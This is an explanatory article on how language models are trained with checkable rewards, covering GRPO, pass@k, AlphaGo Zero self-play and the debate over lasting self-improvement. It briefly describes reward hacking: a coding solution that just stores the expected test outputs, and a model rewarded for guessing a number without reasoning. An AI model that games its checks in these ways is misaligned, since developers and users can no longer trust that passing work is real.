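# Can AI Keep Improving by Learning from Its Own Right and Wrong Answers?

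## How AI models learn from checked attempts, and what lasting improvement would mean

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains AI language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use the method mainly for mathematics and programming, because a program can compare a number with the known answer or run code to test whether it works.

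The model produces the attempts and a machine marks them, so a developer can run the process for a long time without paying people to write solutions. Researchers disagree about whether the models can keep getting better for that long. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a widespread belief that such training lets language models improve themselves continuously, much as Go programs surpassed human players through practice. They doubt that current training does this. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly because people mean different things by "keeps improving".

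### From predicting text to solving problems

A language model takes in text and produces more of it, one token (a short word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every candidate token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are usually billions of adjustable numbers.

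Pre-training gives the weights their first useful values. Developers run a very large collection of text through the model, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, says that this process uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly, including a textbook exercise, though its solution to the exercise may well be wrong.

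Reinforcement learning starts from there and repeats a loop of four steps, which is easiest to follow on a small task. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) published 164 short hand-written programming problems in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They wrote the problems to measure models, not to train them, but the form also suits this loop. One problem asks for a function called `incr_list`, which takes a list of numbers and returns the list with one added to each number.

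1. The training software takes the problem from its collection and gives the description to the model. It also holds some unit tests, which are small checks that run the function on a given input and compare the output with the correct one. Here [1, 2, 3] must give [2, 3, 4].
2. The model makes several attempts, say four. Two of them add one to every number, in slightly different code. Another adds one to the first number only, and the last sticks an extra 1 on the end of the list.
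3. The checker runs all four. The two faulty functions return [2, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 3, 1], fail the test and score 0. The other two score 1. No person reads the code.
4. An algorithm adjusts the weights, using a formula that compares each attempt with the others at the same problem, so that text like the two successes becomes slightly more probable and text like the two failures slightly less.

Then the software moves on to another problem. Nobody shows the model a correct solution, so it learns what is right only from the marks. The loop can therefore reinforce anything the checker accepts. A function that just stored the expected outputs would also have scored 1, which is a simple case of reward hacking.

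The method became standard within a few months. OpenAI announced its o1 model on 12 September 2024, and *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the model's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). It trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying the loop directly to the base model. Each of the 10,400 steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

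### Pass rate and pass@k

The 77.9% is a pass rate, the share of single attempts that are correct. Researchers also call it pass@1, the one-attempt case of pass@k. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

Take a problem that a model solves once in 100 tries on average, each try independent of the others. Its pass@1 is 1%. The chance of failing once is 0.99, and the chance of failing 100 times running is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, about 0.37. So the chance of at least one success, the pass@100, is about 63%. In general, if *p* is the chance of success on one attempt,

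pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The same problem has a pass@16 of about 15%, so a training step that makes 16 attempts at it will usually contain no successes.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, and putting an estimate into the formula gives answers that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore drew 200 attempts per problem, counted the correct ones, and calculated how often a random selection of *k* from those 200 would include at least one correct attempt. The problems varied widely in difficulty. The same model wrote `incr_list` correctly 90% of the time, a function that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list 17% of the time, and one that unscrambles a simple letter code 0.5% of the time.

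Because of that variation, two models with the same average pass@1 can have very different pass@100 scores. A model with a pass@1 of 1% on a 100-problem test has a pass@100 of 63% if it has a 1% chance on every problem, but only 1% if it always solves one problem and never solves the other 99. The best model that Chen and colleagues trained solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% within 100. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have solved practically all of them within 100 attempts.

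Pass@k measures what a model can solve when a perfect checker picks out its correct answers, not how reliably it solves them. Yue and colleagues point out that in mathematics a model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning, and more attempts make such lucky answers more likely. This is less of a problem in code, because a guess will almost never pass a full set of unit tests.

### Thinking for longer

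Developers can also use computing power after training, while the model works on a problem. This is called inference compute. A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it writes, so it can do little calculation if it must answer immediately. Writing out intermediate steps first lets it do more, and it can use each step to produce the next. It can also find a mistake and try something else.

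The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a reasoning stage answered "sugar cube" and then argued that sugar looks dark in coffee. A model that reasoned first considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle. It rejected the pencil and the candle because neither has much to do with height or drowning, and answered "coffee bean". Longer chains of reasoning are not always better, and some wander or repeat themselves.

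Another way to use inference compute is to make many attempts and choose among them. On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI reported 74% for o1 with one attempt per problem, 83% when it took the most common answer out of 64, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Neither method needed access to the right answers, but the first nine-point gain took 64 times as many attempts.

The effects of training and inference are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning changes how much a model writes. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. At step 8,200 the DeepSeek team doubled the maximum length, and both answer length and the score jumped. Some of the improvement in its pass rate therefore came with more computation per attempt. Comparing two models' pass rates can mislead if one model wrote ten times as much as the other.

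### Three meanings of lasting improvement

People who say that this kind of training will keep working may mean that improvement never reaches a ceiling, that it continues but requires more and more resources, or that each gain speeds up the next. The differences between these claims are easier to see with a measure of ability that has no maximum. This section uses the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how many minutes the task would take a skilled person.

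A model whose improvement has no ceiling might still improve too slowly to be of practical use. Suppose one model goes from 10 minutes to 15, 17.5, 18.8 and 19.4 over four equal rounds of training. Each gain is half the one before, and if the pattern holds, the model will never pass 20. Suppose another goes from 10 to 15, 17.5, 19.2 and 20.4, where the gains are 5, then a half of 5, a third of 5 and a quarter of 5. If that pattern holds, the second model will eventually pass any number of minutes, but it will take 31 rounds to pass 30 and 227 to pass 40. The two records are identical after two rounds, so early results alone could not show which pattern a model is following.

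Each gain takes more work than the last, which is easier to see if we count computing power instead of rounds. A model might reach 10, 15, 20 and 25 minutes with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute. Researchers call this pattern log-linear, meaning that multiplying the compute by the same factor always brings the same gain. OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale, where each step along the axis multiplies the compute. If a developer spends ten times as much every year, outsiders see a steady gain of five minutes a year, and the rising cost stays hidden until money, chips or electricity run short. Budgets have at times grown about that fast. According to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1.

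Compounding improvement is a much stronger claim, and it usually involves more than practice on problems. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes how AI systems could do research on AI and build better successors, which would then do the research faster. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that more than 20 researchers put their names to a paper warning that this could compress years of progress into months or less. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

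The growth pattern depends on how quickly the trips round the research loop get shorter. Suppose each trip doubles ability. If the trips take 12 months, then 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, infinitely many fit into 24 months, and the growth curve approaches a vertical line. (No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must break down before then.) If they take 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on, growth is still faster than exponential, but the total time has no limit, so there is no such line. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that forecasters have neglected this intermediate kind of growth. He shows that growth towards a vertical line requires the time per trip to shrink rapidly to zero. That could not happen if every trip included a pre-training run of several weeks, although progress might still be extremely fast.

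Improvement that compounds can also reach a ceiling. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe a "fizzle", in which AI takes over more and more of the research but the results are too small to drive further gains, and ability levels off fairly early. Experts at their July 2025 workshop did not agree on whether AI progress would more likely speed up or plateau.

### One run, a chain of runs, and the trouble with percentages

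Much evidence that improvement levels off comes from single training runs. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the starting model and the set of problems stayed the same, and extra compute went to training on those problems again. Under these conditions, the pass rate rises and then flattens towards a ceiling that depends on the training method and the size of the model.

Developers do not stop at one run, though, and can start the next with a larger base model, a better method or harder problems. For example, a run might lift a model from 20% to 60% on one set of problems and then stall. The developer might then switch to a harder set, on which the same model scores 15%, and a new run might take it to 55%. Both runs flattened, but the model is better after the second than after the first. A flattening run is therefore poor evidence that improvement across successive runs will flatten.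 However, someone or something must keep supplying new problems, checkers that work on them, and the computing power for another run.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, makes a related distinction between two kinds of improvement. In the first, a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, and the improvement converges. In the second, the system also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. Nearly all the papers study the first kind. A chain of runs lies somewhere between the two, because the problems and checkers change but people mostly decide how.

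A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so a model's scores on any fixed test must eventually level off, even if the model keeps improving. This effect appears in a standard formula from educational testing, which gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + e^(d − a)), where *a* is the ability of the person or model and *d* is the difficulty of the problem. Below, ability rises one unit at a time, and the two tests have difficulties of 2 and 6.

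| Ability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 73% | 5% |
| 4 | 88% | 12% |
| 5 | 95% | 27% |
| 6 | 98% | 50% |

Progress would seem to have nearly stopped by the end if measured only by the easier test, but to be speeding up if measured only by the harder one. OpenAI ran into the problem with easier tests in 2024, when leading models did so well on two popular mathematics tests, MATH and GSM8K, that the tests were no longer useful for telling the models apart.

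Scores can level off well below 100%, so the limit of the scale does not explain every plateau. The best recipe that Khatri and colleagues compared had a fitted ceiling of 61% for their smaller model.

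## The argument that improvement need not stop, and the evidence from game-playing programs

A plateau in one training run matters less if the model can then produce better training material for the next. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, and Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, have each argued that models can do this. Both point to Go programs that became far better than any person by playing against themselves.

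### Training material without people

Hinton's version of the argument begins with the supply of data. In a February 2026 interview on the podcast StarTalk, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that returns diminish if the data run out. Early neural-network Go programs learned to copy experts' moves, but copying could not take them much beyond the experts, and there were only so many expert games. A program that played against itself could keep producing new data about which moves were good. Hinton compared this to a plutonium reactor, which makes its own fuel.

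Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* that Hinton applied this reasoning to mathematics at a conference in New York in late May. He called mathematics a closed system, in which AI can pose its own conjectures, test them and learn from the failures. No one has to observe the world to settle whether a conjecture is true. He predicted that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade.

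Hinton also described a training signal that needs no outside data. A model could reason from several things it accepts to a conclusion it rejects. Something must then be wrong with the starting beliefs, the reasoning or the rejection, and training can correct it. For example, a model might accept that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, since this is true for every n from 0 to 39. If it works out the case n = 40, it gets 1,681, which is 41 × 41. This contradiction is easy to resolve because arithmetic shows which belief is false. On many other subjects, a contradiction would show only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a model whose false beliefs were consistent with each other would get no signal.

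Branwen's version, from January 2025, concerns search, the extra inference compute a model uses to try different approaches to a problem. OpenAI had announced o1 four months earlier. Branwen thought the model's main value might be as a source of training data, while most discussion was about what it could do for its users. When o1 reaches a right answer after a long search, a developer can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the clean version. The new model can then find similar answers quickly and use its own search on harder problems.

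Branwen thinks the gains from search would flatten quickly without this further training. Search raises a score at once, but after a while, large further gains require a better model to guide the search.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts. In 400 attempts, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, and training on such successes might raise the rate to one in five. For the chain of improvement to continue, the same training must also help with harder problems. It might raise the success rate on those from one in 10,000 to one in 100, so that a few hundred attempts would probably produce a success.

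Branwen was unsure about this step. Until there is real far transfer (improvement on tasks quite unlike those in the training), o1-style training might be a trick that raises benchmark scores once, after which progress would return to its earlier pace.

### The argument in five premises

The two versions fit together into one argument. Each premise below comes with what would have to be true for it to hold.

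1. **The model never runs out of useful problems.** There must always be new problems that it solves sometimes but not every time. If it always succeeds or always fails, training has no good and bad attempts to compare.
2. **An automatic check can tell good attempts from bad ones.** The check must stay accurate as the problems get harder, and cheap enough to run millions of times.
3. **With more computing power, the model finds better answers than it gives at first.** Some of those answers must be within reach of a search that the developer can afford. A one-in-a-billion chance of success is of little use to someone who can pay for 1,000 attempts.
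4. **Training can build the benefit of that search into the next model.** The next model must pick up methods that work on harder problems as well as the answers to old ones, and it must be large enough to hold what it learns.
5. **There is always room for another round.** The subject must have no limit close to the model's present level, and money and chips must keep up with the cost of each round.

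If all five premises hold, improvement can continue for as long as somebody pays for the computing power. The premises don't imply that each gain will speed up the next, although Lichtenberg reports Hinton saying that AI can "compound endlessly" in mathematics. Better models might speed up later gains by improving the training methods.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games

The company DeepMind built AlphaGo, which learned first from human games and in March 2016 beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It knew the rules and started by playing at random.

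AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a prediction of who will win. Before every move, the search runs 1,600 simulations of the game. Each one follows promising moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, which the network then evaluates. Later simulations more often try the moves that led to good evaluations.

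Suppose the network first gives move A a probability of 10% and move B 60%. The search might find a strong reply to B a few moves ahead, and so use 960 of its 1,600 simulations on A and only 320 on B. Each move's new probability is its share of the simulations, so A now has 60% and B 20%. The new probabilities are usually a better guide than the network's original ones.

The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules decide the winner. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the following quantity, which researchers call the loss:

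loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, *z* is the actual result (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss) and *v* is the result that the network predicted. The second term is a sum over all possible moves, and it is large when the network gave a low probability *p* to a move that the search gave a high probability *π*. The last term discourages very large weights. After training, the network makes the search stronger, the stronger search produces better games, and those games train the network again. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program "becomes its own teacher" and improves by a small amount each round.

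This is a small-scale example of Branwen's chain. Search finds a better move than the network would have chosen, and training then makes the network more likely to choose that move without searching.

To compare this with learning from people, Silver and Schrittwieser's team also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in expert games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human players' moves. But AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours, which supports Hinton's point about the limits of copying.

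In December 2017 DeepMind researchers extended the method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general program trained separately on chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The table gives the preprint's figures for AlphaZero. Stockfish was a champion chess program, and Elmo was a champion shogi program. AlphaGo Lee was the version that beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Master was a later version that beat top professionals 60–0 online.

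| Program and game | Training time | Games against itself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | 4.9 million | Passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Passed Stockfish after 4 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Passed Elmo in under 2 hours |
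| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | Passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours |

AlphaZero's short training times depended on a great deal of hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. A single older chip would have needed more than five years to play just the chess games.

### The rating curve

Go and chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time, wherever the two are on the scale. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee.

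Without search, when the network played the move to which it gave the highest probability, its rating was 3,055, more than 2,100 points lower. So even at the end, search still produced much better moves than the network's first choice, and the network had plenty left to learn.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero still improved very little late in training, as Neumann and Gros (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. They suggest that the networks may have been too small for the computing power used to train them. If the pattern they found in simpler games also holds for Go, networks up to 100 times larger would have reached a higher rating in the same training time. On that account, improvement slowed because the network could not absorb any more, not because the program had run out of data or better moves to copy.

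### What each further gain costs

No one has worked out perfect play for full-size Go, so no one can say how close AlphaGo Zero came to it. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, avoided this problem by using Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He used boards from 3×3 to 9×9, on which an existing program, MoHex, can play perfectly. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models, saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training, and had the versions play one another. He set perfect play at a rating of zero, so all weaker players had negative ratings.

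On each board size, the best rating achievable with a given amount of compute followed the same S-shaped curve. At first, extra compute made no difference, and the models played no better than chance. Then their rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Finally, the curve flattened at zero, the rating of perfect play.

With each extra row and column on the board, the models needed four times as much compute before they improved at all, and seven times as much to play perfectly. The six steps from 3×3 to 9×9 therefore multiply the compute needed for perfect play by about 118,000. Even so, a model could master the 9×9 board in just under three hours on a single graphics card.

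The middle part of the curve is log-linear. Neumann and Gros found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, where ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of compute until the programs were close to perfect play. Their figures imply a gain of about 220 points for each tenfold increase in compute. All these programs could make as much data as their computing power allowed, but each further gain of the same size took many times more computing power than the last. Hinton's remark about data therefore leaves out limited computing power, an important cause of diminishing returns.

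Jones also measured how much training can replace search. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a model play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. For example, a player that had to examine 300 positions before each move would need only about 20 after ten times as much training. Jones was surprised at first that one could so easily replace the other, because he thought search took much less compute than training. His explanation was that search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for all of them.

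This is good evidence for Branwen's claim that training can replace compute-heavy search, at least in Hex. Jones also found that adding search to a fixed model brought large gains that then levelled off. Branwen said this would happen, but had already read and recommended the study, so this is not an independent prediction. A stronger player still needed more training, more search or both.

A program can also stop improving well before perfect play. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained networks of different sizes on checkers and Oware, a board game in which players capture seeds. Playing strength increased with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware programs trained with different settings got higher ratings, so these networks had not reached the limit of the game.

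The cause seems to have been the mix of positions the programs practised on. In these two games, many lines of play lead to a fairly small set of endings, so late positions turn up unusually often in training. Even with unlimited practice and a perfect check, the larger networks became better at judging these late positions but worse at judging early ones, which matter more for winning.

### What Go had that open technical work may lack

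In self-play the opponent always matches the learner's level, because the two are the same program. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused greedily on capturing stones, much as human beginners do, but its opponent was equally weak. Every game also had a winner and a loser, so even random play showed which moves had led to wins.

An open mathematical problem is equally hard however weak the model is. If all of the model's attempts fail, they all score zero, and training has no basis for favoring one over another. This is one reason language models cannot start from random weights as AlphaGo Zero did, since random text will practically never contain a proof. DeepSeek's R1-Zero began with a base model that could already solve some competition problems, so it had successes to learn from. Developers can have models write new problems at a suitable level, but they then need a way to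 check that the problems are sound and the answers are right.

Go also had an exact check that took almost no computation. AlphaZero's designers gave it perfect knowledge of the rules, and it used them to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score the result. Every line of play it searched could therefore occur in a real game.

Proof checkers and program tests supply part of this for technical work. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or a model can write a proof that a computer can check step by step. In Harvard CMSA's *2026 Ding Shum Lecture*, the Princeton computer scientist Sanjeev Arora examined whether AI could use such checks to exceed the human experts whose work it had learned from. In the abstract on Princeton University's *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*, he describes systems that can sometimes escape "cognitive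 wells", where a model's reasoning gets stuck at an answer that small changes cannot improve. He takes this as evidence that self-improvement is feasible, but says important hurdles remain.

Neither kind of check is as complete as the rules of Go. A test covers only the cases its writer thought of. A proof checker needs a proof in formal language, and Asterisk's *Automating Math* notes that writing one takes much more time and space than writing the same proof on paper. Models can now do some of that work, but this takes computing power. Arora's abstract puts the cost of one system for competition-style proofs at $20 to $30 per problem, whereas a computer can score a finished game of Go in a tiny fraction of a second.

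A more basic gap is how the model should choose problems. Every game of Go has the same aim, so a program that wins more often is better at Go. A proof checker can confirm that a statement is true but not that it was worth proving. A model that earned a point for each new theorem could prove that 1,000,001 + 1 = 1,000,002, then do the same with the next number, and continue forever without learning anything. Hinton's loop of conjecture and test therefore needs a way to pick conjectures that are interesting or useful, or at least difficult enough to teach the model something.

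The rules of Go also stay the same, so everything a program learns about the game remains true. The rules for a valid step in formal mathematics are fixed too, but mathematicians introduce new definitions and whole new subjects, where experience with the old ones may be of limited help. Practical programming is even less like Go, since users change their minds about what they want and other people change the software a program depends on.

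Mathematics is not a fixed game and has no known equivalent of perfect play, so the limit that stopped the Hex models need not stop a model that proves theorems. Mathematics is more likely to share the need for more computing power as problems get harder, although mathematical problems have no simple measure of size and no one knows how quickly that need would grow. In Hex, a developer whose computing power grew tenfold every year could master only slightly more than one extra board size a year.

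## How right and wrong answers change a model

A group of attempts at a problem may contain no success to learn from, whereas a game of Go has a winner. The details of the most common training method show how often this happens and help explain why improvement slows within a training run.

### Marking attempts against each other

The method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). "Policy" is the field's word for a model that chooses among actions. GRPO marks each attempt by comparing it with the model's other attempts at the same problem:

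1. The model makes a group of attempts, say eight, and the checker gives each a score of 1 or 0.
2. The training software subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
3. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. The number that comes out is the attempt's advantage.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. A larger advantage gives a stronger push.

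advantage = (score − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The total advantage of the two successes equals that of the six failures, with the opposite sign. Each attempt with the rarer result always counts for more, so if seven of the eight are correct, the one failure gets −2.65 and each success only +0.38.

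If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the model.

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model of similar size to predict the scores. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of memory and computing power.

### Which problems improve the model

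Let *p* be the model's pass rate on a problem. All eight attempts succeed with probability p^8 and all eight fail with probability (1 − p)^8. The chance that a group contains both successes and failures, and so carries a signal, is therefore

chance of a signal = 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

| Pass rate | Chance that a group of 8 carries a signal | Average attempts until the model has both a success and a failure |
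|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 100 |
| 10% | 57% | 10 |
| 50% | 99.2% | 3 |
| 99% | 7.7% | 100 |

The last column uses the formula 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), for a model that makes one attempt at a time and stops once it has both a right and a wrong answer.

A group of eight attempts at a problem has at least an even chance of giving a training signal when the pass rate is between about 8% and 92%. Different problems fall in this range as the model improves. Under the educational-testing formula for ability and difficulty, a model of ability 2 gets a signal from 99% of its groups on problems of difficulty 2, but from only 14% on problems of difficulty 6. At ability 5, the figures are 32% and 92%. The easier problems have become less useful for training, and the harder ones, which were almost useless before, are now more useful than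 the easier ones.

Many problems in real collections fall outside the band. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used records of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, attempting each of 215,608 mathematics problems 64 times. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight attempts would carry no signal. Even in groups of 64, 17% would carry none, partly because the model had failed every attempt at 4% of the problems and succeeded in every attempt at 7%.

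The share of problems that are too easy grows during training. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained one of Alibaba's Qwen math models on the same problems 20 times. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. After the fifth pass, its success rate rose from 69% to 77% on the training problems but stayed at about 72% on new ones.

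A group of attempts can be useful even if it is unevenly split between right and wrong answers. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of a GRPO update is the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between what the right and wrong attempts push the model towards. The standard deviation is 0.5 for four successes in eight attempts and 0.33 for one, so a single success can produce an update two-thirds as large as four successes would. Very hard problems contribute little mainly because successes are rare.

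The rare successes can also be misleading. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that two small Qwen models gained most from problems of medium difficulty and least from hard ones, which they had failed in all eight attempts before training. Training on just the easy and medium problems worked better than training on the full set. When the researchers trained a model on one problem at a time, some of the hard problems made it worse. On one geometry problem, the model wrote only the number 40, with no reasoning, and training reinforced the guess because the number was right.

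### Leaving out groups without a signal

A simple way to handle groups without a signal is to leave them out. *DAPO* (2025) describes a method from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University that discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed groups. With this filter, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, up from 42%. The researchers had already made four other changes, so the filter might have a different effect on its own.

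The filter makes each update more useful, but the model must still produce the attempts that are discarded. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a case where accuracy peaked at around step 75 and filtering then hindered further improvement. The filter also discards most groups on the hardest problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) proposes making more attempts at those problems. At a pass rate of 1%, for example, a group of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of containing both right and wrong answers, compared with 8% for a group of eight. The larger group lets the model learn from problems that the filter would usually drop, but it takes eight times as many attempts.

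*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) identifies a side effect of filtering out groups in which every attempt failed. On hard problems, most wrong attempts are in these groups, where their advantage is zero. Removing them leaves only wrong attempts that carry a penalty. Filtering hardly changes the average advantage of correct attempts, because nearly all of them are in mixed groups, which the filter keeps. On average, the model therefore gets a much stronger push away from its observed mistakes but almost no extra push towards each rare success.

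### Learning from successes and learning from failures

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the effects of learning from right and wrong answers separately. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematical model on 7,500 problems, one only to make its correct attempts more likely and another only to make its wrong attempts less likely. The table gives their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the 2025 AIME.

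| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, both kinds | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, with successes at one-tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

The copy that learned only from failures improved almost as much on single attempts as the one trained with GRPO, though its training never directly rewarded a correct answer. It also kept its ability to find correct answers when given many attempts, while the copy that learned only from successes lost some of that ability. The MATH results are better evidence than the AIME results because the AIME has just 30 problems, so one more solved problem adds 3.3 points to the pass@256 score.

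The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 100%, so changing one changes others. Suppose a model can continue a solution by factorising (50%), substituting (30%) or guessing (20%), and that both factorising and substituting work. If an attempt that factorised succeeds, an update might raise factorising to 59%. Substituting then falls to 24% under Zhu and colleagues' formula, even though it also works. If an attempt that guessed fails and training cuts guessing to 10%, factorising again rises to 59%, but substituting rises slightly, to 31%. Penalising the failed attempt moves probability towards what the model already preferred and keeps the alternatives available.

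This works only if the model already gives a good method some probability. Penalties can make the model guess less, but they cannot teach it substitution if it gives that method no probability. Updates from failures also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake, while updates from successes can keep making it more certain of one approach.

Later experiments suggest that failures alone are often not enough. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models. A Qwen mathematical model improved when trained on only successes or only failures, but less than when trained on both. A model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got worse with either alone. A general Qwen base model learned to guess answers without reasoning when it trained only on successes. When it trained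 only on failures, it eventually produced garbled text, because repeated penalties had moved probability away from likely tokens and towards irrelevant ones.

Both teams got their best results by giving failures more weight than successes. Tang and colleagues preferred a ratio of two to one, and Zhu and colleagues used ten to one, each on a Qwen math model. The best ratio could well differ for other models.

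*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses give a much stronger training signal than random wrong answers. It proposes training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, so that the main model can learn to avoid them.

### One mark for thousands of tokens

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a model reasons correctly for 19 steps and makes a mistake in the twentieth, training makes all 20 steps less likely. Training also makes errors more likely when two of them cancel out and the model reaches the right answer. Working out which steps contributed to a right or wrong answer is called credit assignment.

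A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It carries less when the result is predictable, about 0.08 bits at a pass rate of 1% and 0.01 bits at 0.1%. Identifying one faulty step out of 200 takes at least 7.6 bits, so a single mark can't do it. The marks on R1-Zero's roughly 5.3 million attempts contained at most two-thirds of a megabyte of information.

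Training works anyway because it averages over many attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that marking only the answer still favors correct reasoning, if pre-training has given the model a good enough grasp of logic and facts. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, while the other half use faulty reasoning and are right 20% of the time. In a large group, the average advantage is about +0.7 for the sound attempts and −0.7 for the faulty ones. If the answer were so easy to guess that faulty reasoning was right 80% of the time, the averages would shrink to about +0.14 and −0.14.

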